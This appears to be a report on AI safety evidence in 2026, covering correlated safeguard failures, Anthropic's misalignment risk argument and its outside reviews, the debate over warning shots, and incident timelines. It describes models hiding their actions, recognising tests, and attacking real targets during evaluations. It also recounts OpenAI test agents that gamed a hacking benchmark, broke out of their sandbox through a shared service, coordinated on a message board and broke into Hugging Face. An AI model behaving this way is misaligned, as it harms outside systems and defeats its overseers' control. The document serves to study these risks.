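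XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model the institute tested. The two disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised the evaluation. More tests of the same kind cannot settle this, since both explanations predict better scores.

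Anthropic asks Claude, in its constitution, to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model did this reliably, its awareness of being tested would no longer matter. To check, a developer would have to compare the model's behaviour when it suspects a test with its behaviour when it does not, which is the measurement cheema wants Anthropic to publish.

Tests also become less informative when developers optimise for them. thezvi argues that a company that knows what it will measure is likely to manage its models towards that measurement, even if it never trains directly on the test. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that in November Anthropic urged developers to check AI graders against human experts and warned that small choices in a test's design can change the result. Passing many tests is weaker evidence than it seems if they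 all share a format or a grader that the model has learned to satisfy.

### How layers of safeguards fail together

Developers combine several safeguards because they do not expect any single one to catch everything. The benefit depends on whether the safeguards fail for different reasons. Suppose a dangerous action has to pass three checks that each miss 10% of cases. If the failures are independent, all three miss the same case only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

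Now suppose that one shared cause defeats all three checks in 2% of cases. Each check still misses 10% of cases overall, so it misses about 8.2% of the remaining cases. All three miss the same case by coincidence about 0.05% of the time, which brings the total share that all three miss to about 2.1%. Roughly twenty times as many dangerous actions get through, although each check performs as well as before when tested separately.

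These numbers are illustrative, and so are the alternatives in the table.

| Arrangement | Cases that every check misses |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 0.1% |
| Three checks, with a shared cause in 2% of cases | 2.1% |
| Four checks, with the same shared cause | 2.0% |
| Three checks, with the shared cause reduced to 1% of cases | 1.1% |

Adding a fourth check hardly reduces the chance that all the checks fail, because the shared cause would defeat that one too. Halving the chance of the shared cause almost halves the total chance of failure. A developer with limited time would do better to look for what its safeguards have in common than to add another of the same kind.

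One likely shared cause of safeguard failures is using the same model for several jobs. If one model writes code, reviews it and searches the records for misconduct, a blind spot can affect all three. Another likely cause is dependence on a model's written reasoning. According to thezvi, Anthropic disclosed in its August report that training had put a lot of grading pressure on this reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to write what scores well, which would weaken every safeguard that depends on candid reasoning.

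A mistaken belief about the test environment can also remove several protections at once. The models in Anthropic's four incidents ran without the usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in tests of cyber ability. This made isolation from the internet crucial, and a single configuration error removed it.

To make failures more independent, a developer can have people or another company's model do some of the checking. It can also use limits that do not depend on judging the model's behaviour, such as withholding a permission altogether. None of these is fully independent, since staff may rely on a model's summary and different companies may train on much of the same text. Developers should therefore estimate how often their safeguards fail together, though this is much harder than testing each one separately.

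### Anthropic's argument of August 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 report shows how a developer tries to reach an overall judgement from this kind of evidence. Its section on misalignment covers mainly Mythos 5 and Model 2, the stronger internal model. Anthropic divides misalignment into what it already knows about and what might exist without its knowledge. It then divides the unknown part into misalignment that is pervasive, meaning that it appears across a wide range of situations, and misalignment that depends on context. For each kind,

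risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Anthropic supports its ratings with eight numbered claims. Five of them fill in the terms of this formula.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm | Share that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
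| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

**Limited covert ability.** Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to be good at deliberately undermining oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic bases this on tests in which models struggled to reason without writing their thoughts down, leave incriminating thoughts out of what they wrote, and disguise their actions.

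Much of the argument depends on this claim, because it allows Anthropic to treat a lack of evidence as a good sign. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the initial chance of serious hidden misalignment is 10%. If Anthropic would notice it 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If a model can hide well enough that Anthropic would notice only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 7%. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that the evidence comes from tests, which a model with strong covert abilities might recognise.

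Claim 2 concerns misalignment that Anthropic has already seen, such as models breaking rules to complete a task. The company considers this behaviour worrying but unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because the models seem to be trying too hard to do their assigned work. Anthropic admits that it would be hard to detect a model holding back on safety research. When it published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in the UK institute's tests.

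Anthropic gives four reasons to think severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It has not seen any in earlier models with similar training. When it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the misalignment was easy to notice. It thinks its actual training was unlikely to produce such a problem without visible signs, and its tests before release found none.

These reasons are only partly independent, because each assumes that misalignment would be visible. The break-in at Hugging Face also made Anthropic less confident about what it could learn about ordinary training from its experiments with deliberately misaligned models.

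Context-dependent misalignment is harder to rule out because it might never appear in a test. Anthropic is less confident in Claim 4 and relies partly on how many things a model would have to get right to cause a catastrophe. thezvi points out that the context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Such a model could misbehave in most of its real work and still pass every test, so he doubts that Anthropic's distinction separates more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones.

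For reversible threats, Claim 5 relies on a model having to make several attempts, many of them where Anthropic monitors, and on the company noticing at least one and acting to stop the harm. According to thezvi, the weak point is that Anthropic already sees and tolerates some misbehaviour, so it might mistake an early attempt at something much worse for the kind it tolerates.

This chain does not work for threats that people cannot reverse, since one success may be enough. Anthropic identifies two main cases, a model that escapes and a model that keeps an unauthorised copy running inside the company. It argues that it would probably catch either before serious harm. thezvi is not convinced that the company could reliably stop future escapes. Anthropic treats harm from customers' use separately and considers it less likely than harm from internal use, because customers use the models less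 and are more cautious with them.

Claim 6 addresses the worst case, in which Anthropic has missed pervasive misalignment. The company says only that it would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. thezvi disagrees even with this, because misalignment that has already escaped detection is hard to guard against.

**Sufficient threat modelling.** Claim 7 is Anthropic's view that the eight pathways cover the vast majority of the risk, and the rest of the argument depends on it. Claim 8 adds that deliberately engineered misalignment poses little risk, because it would be hard to do undetected and few people would have a reason to try.

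### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's claims support a "very low" risk rating for the misalignment they cover, but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain, mainly after the UK institute's results. thezvi agrees and adds that Claim 8 would require "low" anyway, because Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low" and the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts.

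Doubt about an argument can affect a risk estimate more than the argument's result does. Suppose a developer is 90% sure of an argument that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, and thinks the chance would be 5% if the argument were wrong. The overall chance is then about 0.6%, most of it from the possibility that the argument is wrong. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer can raise its risk rating without finding a new route to catastrophe.

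Anthropic lists four ways its argument could fail. Models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, or evaluation awareness might be more common. Abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Some context-dependent misalignment might be more harmful and harder to find than the company expects. Three of the four concern what its tests can detect, so running the same tests more often would do little to restore the lower rating.

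### What outside reviewers could check

METR published its review of this argument on October 20 as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). According to thezvi's summary, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

METR (2026) had drawn a similar distinction in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the tests for misalignment. By August, Anthropic listed that possibility among its own limitations.

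The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could assess whether the conclusions followed from the evidence in the report, but they could not search the company's records for evidence it had left out. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any passage. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its feedback led to minor changes in wording and method but did not alter their conclusions.

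Reviewers had seen more the year before, when Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other material for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Two further reviews, published on November 5, drew on much better evidence than the October review, but readers have to take more of it on trust. METR had extensive access to private data for its work on automated research, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers of the October review can see everything the reviewers wrote about their limited evidence.

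The access still made a difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

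Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would worsen the risks METR worries about.

### Evaluators inside the company

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work within an AI company and can examine its systems directly. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would match it.

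Anthropic had already tried something similar. METR's June progress report (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks working inside the company with access to internal systems. An embedded evaluator can ask for records that nobody selected for a report and talk to the staff who produced them. This helps most with the weakness of the October review, its dependence on Anthropic's own account of the evidence.

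How much an evaluator can achieve depends on the terms it works under. Jurkovic and colleagues note that a later Anthropic announcement on independent evaluators described more access than they had, and they expect different terms for future work. McCandlish said the November assessment was separate from the new commitment, so its redactions do not necessarily show what embedded evaluators will be allowed to publish.

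The November assessment offers one useful safeguard for readers who cannot see the evidence. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing material. Without such a right, a company could remove the most troubling evidence and leave a report that looked complete.

Who decides when a review takes place also matters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets rules for how reviewers are chosen, when they review and what they can access. According to thezvi, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. An evaluator already on site could begin before a report is finished, while there is still time to change a decision about a model.

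Outside evaluators would still face the same difficulties with the models themselves. A model may recognise their tests as easily as the developer's, and evaluators who rely on the developer's records are limited by any gaps in them. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic acknowledges in its share-offering documents that its monitoring does not cover every internal and external deployment and may miss subtle or scattered misbehaviour.

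## Should a developer expect a warning before a catastrophe?

Monitoring and outside review can prevent a catastrophe only if there is a visible warning early enough for people to act on it. Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether to expect one. They disagree about how AI abilities grow and about how people respond to uncertain signs of danger.

### The case for expecting a warning

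*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argues for expecting a warning. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) The company bases its safety work on an assumption it calls approximate continuity, which is that general AI abilities will grow fairly predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps. A developer could then extrapolate from today's models to prepare for the next ones. For example, it could strengthen models' isolated environments before any model can copy its own weights out of them.

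DeepMind can tolerate some surprises in AI progress, provided that no model goes in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. Surprises must also be rare enough for the company to do emergency work on each one, and narrow enough that the model is still limited by other abilities it lacks. The less predictable progress is, the wider the safety margin has to be, and DeepMind concedes that beyond some point no company could practically protect against every possible jump.

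Evidence that progress is continuous comes from both AI and other technologies. Some technologies have jumped, on some measure, by more than a century's worth of earlier progress, but such jumps are rare where many people are already working hard on the problem. In AI, researchers have predicted a model's average score on 17 tasks to within one percentage point from models that used a twentieth of the computing power. Other predictions, across a tenfold increase in computing power, missed by up to 20 points. Scores on single tasks are harder to predict, but DeepMind found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% in one step. Its two examples both involved roughly a tenfold increase in training computation or more.

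Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made an economic version of the argument in 2018. He reasoned that before anyone builds a system that can transform the world, someone will build a slightly worse one, and people will already be using it for valuable work. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which would be hard to miss. Even this "gradual" takeoff would be extremely fast by ordinary standards, and the argument is little help in predicting how much notice one company would get of one dangerous ability.

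OpenAI gives a related reason for releasing its models in stages, a practice it calls iterative deployment. It says each release shows the company how people use and misuse a model while the stakes are still limited, and gives governments and the public time to adapt. DeepMind likewise expects a model's users to discover abilities that its own testers missed. But users can't try a model before it is released, so no customer could have found out beforehand what the unreleased OpenAI model that took part in the break-in at Hugging Face could do.

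Misuse of hosted models might give a warning for another reason. People who want to steal money far outnumber people who want to kill thousands, and the developer can see what they try. Suppose, as an invented example, that small misuse is 100 times as common as large misuse and the developer notices one small case in ten. It would then notice ten small cases for every large one, and would have a 10 in 11 chance (91%) of noticing a small case before the first large one occurs. If it notices only one small case in a hundred, the chance falls to 50%.

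The calculation assumes that attempts arrive at random and that both kinds of misuse become possible at the same time. These assumptions are most realistic for cyberattacks, because a criminal who locks one hospital's records uses much the same skills as one who locks a thousand. They are less realistic for pandemic pathogens, because few people have any use for a small attack of that kind. If the model's weights are public, the developer cannot see what users do on their own computers.

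### The case against

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn". A system whose aims conflict with its developer's has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, because people would retrain it or shut it down if it misbehaved. It might therefore behave well until nobody could stop it. Its good record would not be evidence of good aims, and developers could mistake its growing caution for successful training. They would get almost no warning, because the first detectable sign would come at nearly the same moment as the point of no return.

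A misaligned system could cause a catastrophe without warning only if it hid its aims well from the time it first had them. A weaker system might act too early or conceal its actions badly, which would warn the developer. The April documentation for Mythos Preview showed that some models have already tried to hide what they were doing and been caught. This is evidence against the idea that every misaligned model will wait patiently, although nobody can count the attempts at concealment that succeeded. A model could also behave well in tests because it recognises that it is being tested, without having any long-term plan.

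In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, accepts that there may be signs of danger. But he expects people to keep disputing what the signs mean until it is too late.

Yudkowsky starts from an experiment published in 1968, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked groups of three students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups neither reacted to the smoke nor reported it, even when it made them cough. A student alone in the room responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back because they fear looking foolish. He argues that a fire alarm works mainly by letting everyone know at once that it is acceptable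 to leave, since smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is.

Yudkowsky thinks AI will only ever give ambiguous warning signs. When a computer beats the world champion at a game, one person concludes that AI is advancing quickly and another that the game was easier than it looked. Even experts close to the work can misjudge how near a breakthrough is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he oversaw the first one three years later.

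Surveys don't give reliable warning either. In one that Yudkowsky cites, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that, within 44 years, machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question asked about every occupation instead, the figure was 121 years. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared forecasters to someone rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 just before the roll that comes up 1.

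A warning shot is a harmful event, short of a catastrophe, that shows what could follow. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) treats COVID-19 as a warning shot about engineered pandemics. He argues that governments still failed to prepare adequately for the next pandemic, and he sees little reason to expect them to respond better to an AI accident.

A reader of Soares's post pointed out that one pandemic is a small sample. Governments also banned the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and agreed to outlaw biological weapons. A better estimate would compare many such cases and consider how closely each resembles AI and how costly the remedy was.

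People may also disagree about whether an event was a warning. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person sees a near miss where another sees a minor bug that engineers have already fixed. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an event is more likely to change minds if it is striking, sudden and surprising, and it has to come early enough for a response to work. Signs that build slowly may have less effect because people get used to them.

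### Grace's reply, and two separate claims

Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but not with his account of alarms. Grace (2021) points out that people often ignore real fire alarms. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, the participants who sat with calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. In 1979 a fire at a Woolworths store killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly been unwilling to leave their meals. Grace is not sure how well the evidence supports this explanation.

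Grace argues in *Beyond fire alarms* that societies usually respond to danger without an alarm. Evidence accumulates, people discuss it, and a few of them accept the embarrassment of speaking up early, which makes it easier for others. Her examples are climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons, which people came to take seriously without any single moment of alarm. She admits that this process is biased towards doing too little and may be too slow for AI.

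People in this debate often confuse having no warning with failing to act on one. In Bostrom's scenario, no usable sign exists, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly describe signs that people dispute or ignore. If no sign will come, only safeguards already in place can help. If people might ignore a sign, the developer can decide in advance which observations will count as a warning, who must respond and what that person will do.

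A company has an advantage here over the societies that Soares and Grace describe, because it can practise its response and give one person the authority to stop a model. Soares's pessimism about governments therefore applies only partly to a developer acting alone on its own model, and much more to dangers that the developer cannot contain without help from governments or competitors.

*Preparing for a warning shot* notes that early arguments about AI safety often assumed there would be no meaningful public display of misalignment before a catastrophe, and that this assumption now looks weaker. It adds that almost nobody is working on how to respond to a warning shot, and that preparing for ambiguous ones is especially important.

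### How steady progress can look sudden

DeepMind is somewhat reassured that its main risks involve complex plans, which a model can carry out only if it performs reliably. Long plans delay the danger, but they can also make it arrive more abruptly. If an attack has 32 steps and each independently succeeds with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with probability p³².

| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all 32 succeed | Average steps completed before the first failure | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
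|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 9 | 71% |
| 95% | 19% | 15 | 12% |
| 99% | 72% | 27 | Almost zero |

Counting the steps a model completes can give a warning that pass-or-fail results miss. In ten attempts with a model that succeeds at 90% of steps, a developer will probably see no complete attack and may record that the model cannot do the task. By the time the model succeeds at 99% of steps, most attempts work. This would look like a sudden change to a developer that tracked only complete attacks, even though the average number of steps completed had risen from 9 to 15 to 27.

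The UK AI Security Institute has a practice network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a later version finished it in 6 of 10. If every step were equally hard and independent, finishing 30% of runs would require a 96.3% success rate on each step, and finishing 60% would require 98.4%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of complete attacks.

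Ten runs are too few to measure the success rate precisely, so part of the apparent doubling could be luck. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 88%.

Real steps are not independent either. If one step is much harder than the others, a model may fail there every time. A model that always got stuck on step 17 would average 16 steps and never finish, but under the simple formula, a model with that average would finish about one run in five. If its successor learned the missing skill, the success rate could jump from zero to very high. Dependence can also help a model, since information found in one step may make several later ones easier. A model that checks its own work can also repair its mistakes. A developer should therefore record where attempts stop as well as how many steps they complete.

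Researchers had a version of this argument in 2022 and 2023. Wei and colleagues called abilities "emergent" if they appeared in large models but not in smaller ones, and nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that most of the examples resulted from how the tests were scored. A test that gives no credit for an almost correct answer makes gradual improvement look like a jump, for much the same reason as in the table.

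In its review of the dispute, DeepMind largely supports Schaeffer's side but cautions that harm usually depends on the all-or-nothing result, and that researchers may not recognise which smooth measure would have predicted that result until after the jump. That caution still matters, although the examples are now of historical interest because the models in the dispute were far weaker than those of 2026.

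An ability can also spread suddenly without any new training. DeepMind warns that someone outside the company might discover a technique that makes a released model much more capable and requires only ordinary access. Every user of the model could then gain an ability that nobody had tested for safety. The developer might get no warning, even if it had perfectly predicted the results of its own training.

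### What the measurements of 2026 show

Overall capability grew in 2026 at about the same rate as in the previous two years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. The top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. These figures support DeepMind's assumption as it applies to overall capability.

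Cyber ability rose faster than its earlier trend, according to the UK AI Security Institute's results from May 2026. DeepMind accepts such narrow jumps because a model's lack of other abilities usually limits the harm. That is less reassuring for cyberattacks than for most dangers, because a cyberattack can take place almost entirely on computers and a model that is unusually good at it may need little else. Someone making a biological weapon, by comparison, still needs materials and skilled people. An index that averages many abilities can stay close to its trend while the ability that matters for a particular threat model moves well ahead.

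Some capability tests also no longer measure the strongest models reliably. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, the best model scored about 5% in July 2025. Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected version of the set, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time, and considers its estimates unreliable above 16 hours. A saturated test can show that a model has passed an old threshold, but not how close it is to the next one.

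Continuity also offers no guarantee about time. DeepMind assumes smooth progress relative to computing power, data and research effort, and explicitly makes no such assumption about progress per month. If AI systems do more of the research, effort could grow very quickly, and smooth progress relative to effort would look like a jump on the calendar. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* illustrates this with a model from economics:

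growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much additional effort helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, effort grows in proportion to A. Each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the one before if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

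For computer chess, where the data are best, researchers estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Their median estimate for several other fields was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model overestimates speed because it leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and underestimates it because it assumes that nobody adds computers. DeepMind concludes that it has to prepare for the possibility that r is above 1.

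Suppose each doubling in AI capability takes three-quarters as long as the last. If the first takes twelve months, the next three take about nine, seven and five. A developer that keeps its safeguards one doubling ahead of its models would start with a year's notice and soon have only five months. If it needed six months to prepare, it would run out of time even with tests that were accurate throughout.

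### Thresholds that depend on a warning

A rule such as "if a model crosses this threshold, then add these safeguards" depends on warning. Someone has to notice the crossing before serious harm occurs, the safeguards have to be ready or quick to build, and the company has to keep its promise. Anthropic adopted such rules in 2023 for risks that did not yet exist but could emerge rapidly, according to its announcement *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

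Developers can guard against late detection with a safety buffer, which means acting at a capability level somewhat below the dangerous one. The buffer has to cover all the progress a model could make between two tests, plus any it could make while the developer prepares safeguards.

In an invented example, the danger begins when a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. The developer tests every three months and needs another three to prepare its safeguards, so the buffer has to cover six months of progress. METR found that the length of tasks that models could complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, it grows 1.8-fold in six months, so the developer has to act when a model reaches 8.8 hours. More recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months, or 2.8-fold growth in six months, so the developer would have to act at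 5.7 hours.

A buffer based on an outdated trend can fail even when progress is perfectly smooth. At the faster rate, models would go from the old line of 8.8 hours to 16 hours in about three and a half months. If a model passed the old line just after a test, a developer still using that line would find out at the next test, three months later. The developer would then have about two weeks for work that takes three months.

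A company can also act when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, but would "bias towards caution" and apply its stricter ASL-3 protections (*New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*). This worked because Anthropic had already defined those protections and was able to put them in place.

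### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, it could use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act, in addition to triggering its own safeguards. The threshold would have served as something like Yudkowsky's fire alarm, a signal that everyone could recognise at the same time.

By February 2026 Anthropic had concluded that this part of its plan had not worked. Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it often could not tell whether they had passed them, a situation it called the "zone of ambiguity". In biology, models passed most of the tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with people might have settled the question, but they took so long that stronger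 models were available by the time the results came in. Anthropic added safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking others to do the same.

Yudkowsky predicted something close to this for society in general, and it happened to a company that had access to its own models and had written its own thresholds. Thresholds can still be useful, but they worked better as a reason for one company to prepare than as a signal that convinced others. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to develop better filters for dangerous biology, and other developers adopted similar policies within months.

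Anthropic said it also made the change because governments had moved slowly and were paying more attention to competitiveness and growth than to safety, and because one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards it had envisaged for later thresholds. For example, the research organisation RAND judged the level of security meant to stop the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Even a long and unmistakable warning would not be enough to put such a safeguard in place unless governments helped.

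Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy separates the company's own plans from its advice to the industry. It introduced a published roadmap of non-binding safety goals, on which the company grades itself, and requires a risk report every three to six months. It also dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, a change that the publication Transformer covered in *The end of voluntary pauses*.

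TIME noted in 2025 that critics feared developers might abandon their voluntary policies when they mattered most. In the same month, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported an earlier retreat by Anthropic, which had promised in 2023 to define the next threshold and "warning sign evaluations" for it before training a model at the ASL-3 level. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, it had published a general description of the next threshold but not the detailed tests. A spokesperson said the 2023 policy was outdated and a later revision had replaced it. Obsolete asked what a commitment means if the company can withdraw it without public scrutiny.

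Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, had defended revising such policies in general. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he compared if-then commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and improves as it learns. He thought AI was moving too fast to wait for methods as rigorous as the nuclear industry's, which could take decades to develop. He suggested that critics look less at the lack of rigour and more at how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the questions they list as open.

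By Karnofsky's standard, Anthropic was right to say openly that its thresholds were ambiguous. It is harder to decide what should replace a threshold as the point at which the company must act. Regular reports are useful for explaining a risk, but they are a slow way to warn of one. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows between 1.7-fold and 2.8-fold between reports. Anthropic can publish updates sooner, as it did for Mythos Preview in April, but a report still leaves the company free to decide how to respond to the danger it describes. Risk might therefore rise in small steps without the company ever deciding to stop.

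### What Anthropic tells investors

In its own documents, Anthropic does not count on getting a warning. Its August risk report listed sudden changes in abilities or tendencies among the ways its argument about misalignment could fail. Anthropic goes further in the registration statement for its share offering, where it says that progress could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" because AI now contributes to its research (quoted in KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that models could pass flaws on to their successors in ways that would be hard to detect or repair.

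Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info* reports another admission in the prospectus, that models can develop unexpected abilities in training and that Anthropic may discover some of them only after release. In that situation, DeepMind hopes users will find what testers missed. Such a discovery could be a warning or the start of the harm, depending on who makes it.

The filing also covers harm that happens too fast for people to stop. According to NDTV, Anthropic warns that agents working alone for hours or days could change code, delete data, break into other systems or complete financial transactions "before effective intervention is possible". A capability threshold offers little help here, because the developer may have known for months that its agents could do all of these things, and may have released them for those abilities.

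Companies list risks in these filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Jay Ritter, a finance professor, told CBS News that long lists are common. The statements are weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks these failures are. But its safety staff also take the failures seriously, and since Anthropic tells investors that it may be unable to intervene in time, it has a reason to plan for that case.

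## How much warning did the incidents of 2025 and 2026 give?

Developers have published enough dates to measure how long some incidents went unnoticed. The table covers misuse, missing safeguards and mild losses of control. Dates are in 2026 unless another year appears. The delay is a range where a company named only a month.

| Incident | Began | First detectable sign | Developer noticed | Those affected were told | Time before the developer noticed | Harm |
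|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spies use Claude for hacking | Unknown | Unknown | Mid-September 2025 | Over about the next ten days | Unknown | Break-ins at a few of about 30 targets |
| Anthropic's biology filters are off for contractors | Unknown | The day the filters went off | By August | Unknown | Up to eleven months | Unknown |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks real targets | January | During the test run | August | Date unknown | Six to eight months | Break-ins at outside organisations |
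| Three other Claude models attack real targets | April at the earliest | During the test runs | July 24 | From July 27 | Up to about 16 weeks | Stolen credentials, copied and deleted data, malicious software on 15 systems |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian health portal | June 18 | June 18 | August 11 | September 10 | 54 days | Unauthorised access |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 | May 8 | Signs from May 26, the break-in on July 20 | July 20 | 9 days after the break-in | Code run on 41 servers, credentials and private code copied |
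| Models act against real targets in UK government tests | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown (the testers reported it on August 4) | Unknown | Unknown | Unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| An OpenAI agent reaches an outside chatbot | September 20 | September 20 | September 20 | Unknown | About 15 minutes | Limited internet access |

The delays ranged from 15 minutes to most of a year, depending mainly on when someone looked. In September, a monitor was following the OpenAI agent as it worked. The Australian case and Anthropic's test incidents sat unnoticed in the records until a later review. The break-in at Hugging Face was an exception, because OpenAI's staff saw several signs beforehand but misjudged them.

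### The break-in at Hugging Face

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI ran them as agents on a test called ExploitGym, in a closed environment with the usual cyber safeguards off. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents that were stuck looked for other ways to get a passing score.

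This behaviour had appeared in training two months earlier. On May 8 an agent without internet access needed files from the internet and tried, unsuccessfully, to break into a software service that many agents shared. Four days later, another agent left a note in the service asking others for a missing file, and such notes gradually grew into a message board. By May 26 agents were using the service to reach the internet.

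OpenAI had at least three chances to intervene before the break-in.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did | Time left before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI describes no response | About 45 days |
| June 27 | An alert about scanning on the internal network, which responders traced to the hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop | About two weeks |
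| July 5 | Evidence that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service, which had crashed the night before | They took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on July 7 | Five days |

Detection was not the main problem on any of these dates. The June 27 responders had worked out much of what was happening, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand how important the message board was when staff rebuilt the service a week later. The repair closed the routes that agents had used but did not change the models, one of which had been in training while the message board and the internet connection were available.

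Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online (all times UTC). That evening they set up the message board they would use for the attack. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged on the board by July 13.

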